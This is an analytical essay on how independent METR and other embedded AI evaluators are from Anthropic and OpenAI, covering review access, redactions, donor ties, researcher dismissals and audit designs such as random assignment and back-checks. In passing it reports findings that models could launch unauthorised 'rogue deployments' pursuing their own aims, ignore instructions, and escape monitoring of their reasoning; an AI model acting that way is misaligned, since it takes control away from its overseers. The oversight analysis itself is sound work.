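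The less favourable explanation is that METR dropped or softened some criticisms after weeks of discussion with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR said that Anthropic's publication review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone. But that review came at the end, so the statement doesn't cover the earlier discussions. Without the earlier draft, readers can't match the missing issues to changes in Anthropic's report.

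The first explanation is probably true of most of the issues, since METR describes specific corrections, but it may not be true of all of them. Even after a complete fix, the final report makes the company look more careful to readers than it was when it wrote the first draft.

METR handled this better in its May 2026 review. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The first version assessed Anthropic's report as it stood, and the second assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR published both and recommended the first. It explains in an appendix that the second leaves out one minor issue and one significant one, the survey answer that Anthropic had miscounted and that METR expected it to correct. Readers can see why METR dropped that criticism, but they can't see what changed between 25 March and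 27 April.

### Redactions and vetoes

A right to redact lets a company remove particular passages, such as details of how it trains its models, while a veto lets it stop the whole review. Anthropic had both rights over METR's May 2026 review and used neither. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

Anthropic still had a veto in October 2026, when METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic promised evaluators employee-like access, and they saw only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from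 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic let them publish this without redactions.

The terms differed for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information. The table compares the four reviews.

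| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | Redactions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions, one interview | Review before publication | None | Risk low |
| May 2026 | Supplement with non-public evidence, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | None | Risk very low, but evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | None | Risk probably low, but report far from adequate |
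| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Some important to the conclusions | Risk low, but models may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

Anthropic made significant redactions only in the review for which METR had the most access. This makes sense, because an evaluator that sees more confidential information has more to leave out. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research. METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing.

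The November review is probably more useful to readers who trust METR, because METR had much more evidence and admitted what it could not show. Readers who suspect METR of being too friendly to Anthropic may learn more from the October review, because they can follow the argument themselves.

A company can also ask an evaluator to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, because customers may meanwhile use a model they would otherwise have avoided.

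### The next invitation

After publication, the company decides whether to work with the evaluator again. Anthropic, at least, kept working with METR after blunt criticism. METR called the company's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and by autumn Anthropic had given METR far more access.

Anthropic still controls METR's access. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic had good reasons to be generous with access in 2026, when politicians and its own former employees were demanding more oversight. METR's experience that year doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a verdict delayed a profitable model, or if public attention moved elsewhere.

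### Does published criticism prove independence?

METR's harsh reviews are some evidence, but not proof, that Anthropic doesn't control it. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's report "far from adequate", a phrase that any journalist or rival could quote.

But Anthropic could have vetoed that review, so the phrase also shows what Anthropic was willing to let people read. It must have judged that publication would do less harm than a veto, or thought that blocking criticism was wrong. Either way, Anthropic tolerates at least this much criticism, but nobody knows how much more it would accept.

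METR also agreed in all four reviews that the risk was low. It may well have been right each time, but criticism of a company's argument does the company much less harm than a finding that delays a release. Published reviews in which METR rejected a company's main conclusion would be much stronger evidence that it can say what it thinks.

A company's veto can also affect a review even if the company never uses it. An evaluator that has spent two months on a draft has a reason to avoid wording that might lead the company to block publication. METR's bluntness suggests that it doesn't soften its wording much, but a smaller evaluator with less public support might.

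### Reviews that readers never see

Suppose evaluators begin 20 reviews in a year, of which 12 would be favourable, five mixed and three harsh. Companies veto two of the harsh ones, and an evaluator abandons a mixed one after a company stops answering its questions. Of the 17 published reviews, 12 (71%) are favourable and one is harsh. Among all 20, 60% would have been favourable and three harsh. Readers would get too favourable a picture even if every published review were honest.

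Companies can also avoid a critical review by never asking for one, so comparing companies by their published reviews is risky. Anthropic has received several critical reviews partly because it invited METR to write them. A company with none may have better safety practices than Anthropic or much worse ones.

A public register of engagements would help reveal reviews that evaluators begin but never publish. Medical researchers register many clinical trials before they start, so that others can notice when results go unpublished. An evaluator could record the company, the start date, the general subject and whether the company has a veto. It would later record whether it published the review, abandoned it or the company vetoed publication. In the example above, readers would see 20 entries and 17 reviews, and could ask about the other three.

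The missing reviews might have innocent explanations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 in 2026 because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. An evaluator testing such a model might reasonably drop the work. A register would also not cover reviews that no company commissioned, or show whether an evaluator had softened its criticism.

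Companies may object that an entry would reveal an unreleased model. The evaluator could leave out the model's name, or publish the entry a few months late. Anthropic set a partial precedent by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the February 2026 risk report. If Anthropic had then vetoed the review, people would have noticed that it never appeared.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

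An evaluator's access also depends on whether the company's employees feel free to talk to it. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

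Balesni and Korbak both believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. According to Balesni, OpenAI said in a final call that it had lost trust because Balesni talked too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given the reason only verbally, without details, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak also suspected that the real reason was Korbak's warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

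In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. Wang replied that the access dated from earlier work and that the IT department had not removed it when asked.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said the three fired employees had broken clear policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

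Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI did not publish what information it thought the employees had mishandled. The accounts may be compatible, since an employee could break a rule about confidential information while sincerely trying to help METR, especially if the rule was unclear. METR's silence doesn't help settle the dispute either. METR may have wanted to protect its access to OpenAI, but it would probably have said nothing anyway because of its confidentiality policy.

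Whoever is right, the dismissals make an evaluator's job harder. An OpenAI employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong also doesn't know what is safe to tell METR. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

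### The terms for embedded evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of AI models. In September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like" access, but the announced terms are much narrower.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that normally only OpenAI's staff can use, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing, equipment and desks. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

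OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It has good reason to check for security risks, and it wouldn't want a tester who owned shares in a competitor. But it is odd for the company under evaluation to judge the evaluator's conflicts, because it could keep out someone it expected to be tough. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

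Transluce writes its own report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models used only inside OpenAI. This restriction is serious because a company's newest models may cause harm before it releases them. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will see them. However, that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public would have to rely on it to act.

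Apollo Research has a longer engagement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This limit, which also applies to redactions, will be hard to enforce because an embarrassing fact about how a company trains a model is often also a trade secret.

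Apollo's access to employees is more restricted. It may speak freely only with those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under its terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

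Suppose an employee tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim. But asking OpenAI could reveal who talked, and that is a lot of risk to expect an employee to take a few weeks after the dismissals.

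METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like consulting than outside scrutiny.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. An evaluator with Slack access could learn about problems that nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The three former OpenAI researchers see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was one of the main jobs Dario Amodei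 had proposed for embedded evaluators.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has access closer to the original idea, but the team's size may come to limit its work more than its access does. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

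Under one of its terms, Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This term would be worth copying everywhere, because if OpenAI refuses to show Transluce a test's results, readers will at least know which test to ask about.

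## The 2026 dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, critics accused METR of being too close to Anthropic to judge it. They focused on METR's founders, friends and donors, and said little about contracts or redactions. Most of the ties they listed exist, though several are old or indirect.

### From an essay to a call for an investigation

The argument started over *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that AI companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly. As a first step, each company would embed outside evaluators to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and committed Anthropic to this step immediately, as Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

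Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors work for a government, whereas METR was chosen by Anthropic. Amodei also wanted companies to agree on safety standards without waiting for laws, and thought this would go better if embedded evaluators verified compliance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR's role could then grow well beyond reviewing one company's reports, to checking whether Anthropic's competitors had slowed down as promised.

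Two days later the Substack author Kevin Bass published a long post on X about what he called the "Anthropic Network". Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on the rising value of Anthropic shares that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put into the Good Ventures foundation. He said the same money pays for journalism that frightens people about AI, which creates demand for evaluators like METR. He concluded that METR could not let Anthropic fail, and called on Congress to investigate. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos published *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which repeated the allegations without checking them.

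The New York Post followed on 15 September with Barrabi (2026), *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, which traced METR to leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The next day The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeated much of this. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also questioned METR's independence, according to Infobae.

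Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", Protos reported. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that works with Good Ventures. METR states in its published policies that it takes no money from AI companies or their employees and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

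Nobody has produced evidence for Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Infobae found no proof that METR follows Anthropic's instructions or that the two are coordinating to capture regulators. The narrower allegations deserve more attention.

### The Alignment Research Center and Anthropic's trust

Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when METR was a team there, had worked at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. The Blaze, citing the New York Post, reports that the two were once housemates. Critics infer that METR is connected to Amodei through his friendship with Christiano.

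Accounts differ on Christiano's role in creating METR. Infobae reports that ARC hired Beth Barnes to lead the new project, while TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* says Barnes founded it alone within ARC. METR left ARC in December 2023.

METR's best answer to the charge is this separation, but it took time. In 2024, Barnes and several colleagues were still receiving some pay from a related organisation, probably ARC. METR's later tax returns should show whether those payments stopped, but not whether anyone at METR still asks Christiano for advice.

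Christiano was also a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and whose members own no shares in it. Anthropic named Christiano among the first trustees in September 2023, so for part of that autumn the head of METR's parent organisation was also helping to oversee Anthropic. Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

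That was a real conflict of interest, and ARC's records would show whether Christiano stepped aside from its dealings with Anthropic. But METR didn't publish its first review of an Anthropic risk report until October 2025, 18 months after Christiano left the trust. Even a strict cooling-off period would probably have ended by then.

### A marriage and a 2022 grant

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to The Blaze. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022, when Karnofsky was one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives and ARC included METR's team.

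METR says that this money was separate from its own work. The grant agreement would show how ARC had promised to spend it, and ARC's accounts would show how ARC actually spent it. Even if ARC spent none of the grant on evaluations, the grant might still have helped fund them indirectly, because a charity that receives money for one team can spend more of its other money on another. If ARC had $3 million of its own and received $1.5 million for theoretical research, it could move some of its own money from theory to evaluations without breaking any promise.

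Karnofsky's marriage was a conflict of interest more for Open Philanthropy than for ARC. Open Philanthropy's records would show whether he disclosed it and recused himself from the decision. METR could not have made him do either.

The marriage could affect a METR report now only if Karnofsky had some influence over METR's funding or staff. His job at Anthropic strengthens his tie to the company but leaves him less able to influence METR through the grant-maker, unless former colleagues there still want to please him. No published evidence shows that they do, or that METR would know if they did.

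### From a donor's shares to a METR report

Bass's argument about money needs a longer chain:

> Moskovitz's Anthropic shares → Good Ventures → grants recommended by Coefficient Giving → METR → METR's researchers → a finding about Anthropic

The table gives what would have to be true at each step for the shares to influence a finding.

| Step | What is known | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
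| Shares to foundation | Moskovitz says the foundation holds them | The stake is large and the foundation cares about its value |
| Foundation to grant-maker | They are legally separate but work closely together | Grant-makers consider Anthropic's share price when choosing whom to fund |
| Grant-maker to METR | It supported ARC in 2022; METR's public list of supporters names neither organisation | METR receives money from them, perhaps through another fund, or hopes to |
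| METR to its researchers | METR tells the public who many of its donors are | Researchers believe that a harsh report would cost METR money |
| Researchers to finding | METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence | Someone softens a judgement and colleagues don't reverse it |

METR doesn't present its list of funders as complete. The list also includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine gifts from several donors, so a donor's money could reach METR without the donor being named.

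The size of the stake is uncertain. Protos reports that Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Bass gives this figure as the minimum, although it is based on Forbes's upper limit.

Bass also claims that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available return lists assets of $10.1 billion. If that figure included the stake at $500 million, revaluing the stake at $7.7 billion would bring the total to $17.3 billion, and Anthropic would make up about 45% of it. That is a very large holding in one company, but not a majority. The true share could be much lower or higher, depending on what else has changed.

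The return can't settle this because it lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private investments under general headings. If Anthropic goes public, as The Indian Express reports it is preparing to do, later returns could name its shares. The foundation could also sell them more easily, and selling them would remove its direct interest.

The weakest part of Bass's argument is the claim that METR would protect Anthropic to protect its own funding. Suppose METR received $3 million a year from a foundation with $17.3 billion in assets, including $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares. If a harsh report reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $77 million, or about 0.45% of its assets. If it then cut all its grants in proportion, METR would lose roughly $13,000. Even if Anthropic went bankrupt, METR would lose about $1.3 million of the grant.

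METR would have more to fear from an annoyed donor. A foundation that had just lost $77 million might decide not to renew METR's $3 million. Moskovitz's reply doesn't fully answer this worry, because someone who gets no personal benefit from a foundation's shares may still care a great deal about how much the foundation can give away. Berger's reply doesn't fully answer it either, since Coefficient Giving can recommend larger grants when Good Ventures has more money, whoever owns the shares.

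Congress could test this part of the chain better than a journalist, because a committee could demand the foundation's list of holdings, its grant agreements and any messages in which donors discussed METR's reports. The committee would find it much harder to establish what METR's researchers feared.

### Investors who appear on METR's own list

Bass focused on Moskovitz, but two other investors have clearer links to METR's current donors. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor in its first large funding round, announced in 2021. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to funding for METR. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested in the same round and co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which METR also lists as a supporter.

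Either investor may have sold shares since, and neither tie shows that anyone pressured METR. But these chains are shorter than the one through Good Ventures, because the money goes to METR through organisations that METR names.

METR's public rules bar gifts from AI companies and their employees but don't mention investors. So an investor with $500 million of Anthropic shares can apparently donate, even though an Anthropic engineer with $50,000 of them can't. The distinction makes some sense because the engineer may also have friends and a career to protect at the company, but the investor could lose far more money from an unfavorable report and could donate much more.

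Banning every donor who invests in AI companies would be too strict. Many large foundations own some AI shares, if only through index funds, and METR would have to turn away donors with no real financial interest in its findings. It could instead ask anyone giving more than, say, $500,000 whether they or their foundation hold a direct stake in a company it assesses, and publish the answer. METR couldn't verify every reply, but a false one would embarrass the donor as well as METR.

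### What $71 million changes

The accusations came just after METR's funding had grown substantially. On 14 August 2026, METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments, about five times its total contributions for 2024.

The comparison exaggerates METR's growth because a commitment can cover several years. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative, promised about $17 million for METR's part of a joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). This was more than all the contributions on METR's 2024 tax return, so METR must have recorded some of the money in another year. Protos doubled the $71 million to get an "annualized" $142 million, which is misleading for the same reason. If the $71 million covers three years, that is about $24 million a year, still nearly three times what METR spent in 2024.

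METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as a way to keep its evaluations trustworthy. METR's supporters range from the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute to funders with ties to effective altruism. If the largest supporter provides 15% of METR's income, METR can risk losing its support by offending it.

A long list of donors is much less reassuring if the same report could offend them all. Suppose ten donors each provide 10% of an evaluator's income, and six have large investments in AI companies. No single donor has much power, but 60% of the income comes from people who would lose money if a report damaged the industry. Donors may also talk to one another or follow the same adviser, so the evaluator could lose several of them over one report.

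METR doesn't publish how much each donor gives, so outsiders can't do this calculation. METR would answer more of the critics' questions by publishing a table of its ten largest donors, with each donor's share of its income and large AI holdings, if any, than by repeating that its funding is broad.

The new money makes METR better able to survive losing a donor. How much better depends on whether donors can withdraw their commitments, which only the grant agreements would show.

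### Effective altruism and the direction of the bias

The ties to effective altruism are the loosest and probably attracted the most attention. The Blaze, citing the New York Post, reports that Barnes had close links to the movement at university, and Infobae reports that several of METR's main funders have links to it. Critics infer that METR's staff share a belief in catastrophic AI risk with many people at Anthropic, and so will take the company's side.

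thezvi, in *AI #189*, described the wider campaign against effective altruism as an ad hominem attack on anyone connected with AI safety. That is a fair description of complaints about "globalists", which have no bearing on whether a test was sound. It is less fair to people who ask who funds METR, since METR itself cites its funding as evidence of its independence.

Tax returns and recusal records cannot settle whether a shared outlook has biased METR. METR's findings offer a little evidence, but almost any report would fit Bass's theory, because a reassuring one would help Anthropic and an alarming one would increase the fear that METR supposedly profits from.

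The claim about fear has some documented support in journalism funding. Protos reports that Coefficient Giving has awarded $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that Tarbell acknowledges Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says its donors don't control its reporting. The grants show that one funder pays for both AI safety work and journalism about AI, but not that the journalism is false or that METR had anything to do with it.

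A better test is whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than its competitors. A donor with Anthropic shares has a reason to want that, whereas a general fear of AI should affect METR's view of every company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, led a METR study of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They concluded that AI models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without permission to pursue its own aims, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The finding included Anthropic, but the study wasn't designed to rank the companies and might not reveal a subtler difference in treatment.

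METR's November 2026 review found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for a slowdown, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out the contrast. The result also seems to have surprised METR's staff. thezvi reports that they hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

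A finding that contradicts the researchers' expectations is at least some evidence that they didn't start from the conclusion. It is weaker evidence of whether they were loyal to Anthropic, because politicians may have read the result as a reason to restrain the company and investors may have read it as a reason to buy its shares.

### Can a small community oversee itself?

Bak-Coleman (2026) made the most careful case against METR in November, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which mapped links among AI companies, billionaires, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that a reasonable outsider wouldn't see such a group as independent, just as few people would trust an oil-industry watchdog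 funded by charities whose donors had invested in BP and Shell. He doesn't claim that any particular person is dishonest.

This argument is stronger than Bass's because it doesn't depend on a donor threatening anyone. Suppose ten groups want to start evaluating AI companies. Four think the dangers are overblown, three think the companies are too reckless to work with, and three think the dangers are serious but companies will improve if outsiders advise them. If the main donors hold the third view, they will fund the last three groups. Even if every report those groups publish is honest, the public will hear only part of the range of informed opinion. Recusal can't fix this, because the donors chose which groups to fund before anyone had a project to step aside from.

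Bak-Coleman also uses METR's own standard to criticize it. In its conflict policy, METR tells staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. This is a good question, but METR answers it itself. The quoted test also concerns staff who work on an assessment, so it doesn't clearly cover donors. METR could ask a few hundred people how much they trust a particular report before and after reading a full list of METR's ties, including those of its donors.

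Bak-Coleman's comparisons with other industries have limits. One is with a foundation for a smoke-free world that the tobacco company Philip Morris funded directly. Anthropic doesn't fund METR, and an investor's foundation is a step further removed. Bak-Coleman would answer that routing money through a charity doesn't remove the influence. That seems right in principle, but the influence probably weakens with each step, and Bak-Coleman offers no way to estimate how much remains.

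METR's defenders can reply that almost everyone in a small field is connected, and that a critic who follows enough steps could link METR to every company it has assessed. Barnes and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, so anyone who counts ties should expect METR to be lenient towards Anthropic's main competitor as well. On this view, a tie matters only if it changed a finding, and Bass's post doesn't identify a METR finding that would have been different without one. METR has also said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, at some risk to its access.

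Excluding everyone with ties would also shrink an already small pool of experts. Well before the September dispute, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum argued that METR wasn't independent but saw no organisation better placed to do the work.

The defenders have the better argument about METR's existing reports. The known ties are a reason to read the reports carefully, and perhaps to trust a reassuring conclusion slightly less, but they don't justify ignoring the evidence. On Amodei's proposal, the critics are more persuasive than the defenders. If companies promise to slow down and METR is the main organisation checking, a mistake that its staff, donors and friends are all inclined to make could go unnoticed for a long time.

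Adding more evaluators helps only if they come from outside the same funding network. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, according to Reuters. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, received $1.9 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024. The financial link between Moskovitz's shares and an evaluator of Anthropic is therefore much better documented for SecureBio than for METR, although hardly anyone accused SecureBio of anything. Faculty doesn't depend on these donors, but Accenture, a consulting firm, has its own commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies.

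## Outside checks that do not rely on the evaluator's word

Evaluators from outside METR's network would bring other opinions, but readers would still have to trust each of them to follow its own rules. Some industries rely less on that trust because someone other than the audited company chooses or pays the auditor, repeats part of the work, or can take away the auditor's licence. The best evidence that such measures work comes from an experiment on polluting factories in India.

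### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting plants to commission a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

The four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about the same size. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the economists changed several things at once:

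- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. The economists called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Control-group auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but the economists' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

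Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and became more honest only at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules, not from hiring better people.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

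Because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, the experiment can't show which change mattered most. An AI regulator that copied only the central payments might get much less of the benefit.

### Having someone else choose the evaluator

In an assignment system for AI, a public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators. When an AI company had nearly finished a model, it would notify the body, which would remove evaluators with a conflict of interest and pick one of the rest at random. The company would have to give that evaluator access and could object only on stated grounds, such as a security risk.

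If someone other than the company chose the evaluator, the company could no longer switch evaluators after a harsh report, which would remove most of the financial pressure on the evaluator. It would not remove the conflict of interest for a tester who hopes to work for the company later.

Choosing an evaluator by random draw requires a large enough pool, and AI has few evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. Most evaluators also specialise. Suppose a model needs testing for whether it can help with biological weapons, and only three evaluators on the list can do it. If one has a grant from the company's foundation and another is busy with a competitor's model, only one is left to choose.

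Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period with one company, but rotation would run into the same shortage.

The Gujarat plants also had no choice about the audit. In a voluntary scheme, an AI company could withdraw if it disliked the evaluator it was assigned, and the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. Random assignment therefore probably needs to be required by law.

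### Paying evaluators from a common pool

The most detailed plan for pooled funding is the AI Assessment Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on top companies' capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund would both select and pay the evaluators.

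Ten million dollars would pay for about 16 to 33 basic audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000.

The main objection is that an industry body would hold the money, at least at first. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led group, to bring the founding members together and supply the first funds. An evaluator might then depend on all the member companies together instead of on one, and the body could quietly stop hiring evaluators whose reports annoyed its members.

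Koivula and Tlaie partly address this by having an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Meridian Institute initially ran the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund in a similar way. This helps, but how much depends on who appoints the nonprofit's board and whether a company can stop paying. If five companies contribute $30 million each and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and the other four see that they can leave too. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Until there is one, companies could at least sign binding commitments to pay for several years.

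Anthropic said that funding should come "from pooled or government sources" in the long term, but for now it is paying Accenture directly for its embedded team, CNBC reported.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and the businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. (Two of their co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance.)

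However, an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. If the limit is $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion. It may therefore pay for good tests of everyday failures but neglect tests for the catastrophic risks that METR and SecureBio study.

A pooled fund would matter much more to Apollo Research than to METR, which already refuses AI companies' money. Both would still depend on the companies for access unless the companies had to grant it to whichever evaluator the fund chose.

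### Repeating a sample of evaluations

Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because pollution is easy to measure twice. A technician can return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, and the law sets a limit for the reading. AI evaluators have no such common limit, so nobody can look for a suspicious cluster of results just below it.

Scoring is the easiest part of an evaluation to repeat. A second team could rescore a random 10% of the stored transcripts without seeing the original scores. This would catch lenient scoring with fairly little work, but it would not catch an evaluator that chose easy tasks or gave up too soon.

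To check for those problems, the second team would have to retest the same version of the model. Even then, chance would affect the comparison. Suppose the evaluator reports that a model completed 30% of tasks of a certain kind, and the model completes nine of the second team's 20 new tasks of that kind, or 45%. With only 20 tasks, the second figure has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the two results are compatible. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 380 tasks. A small sample would reveal a gap as large as Gujarat's, between 7% and 59%, but not slight leniency.

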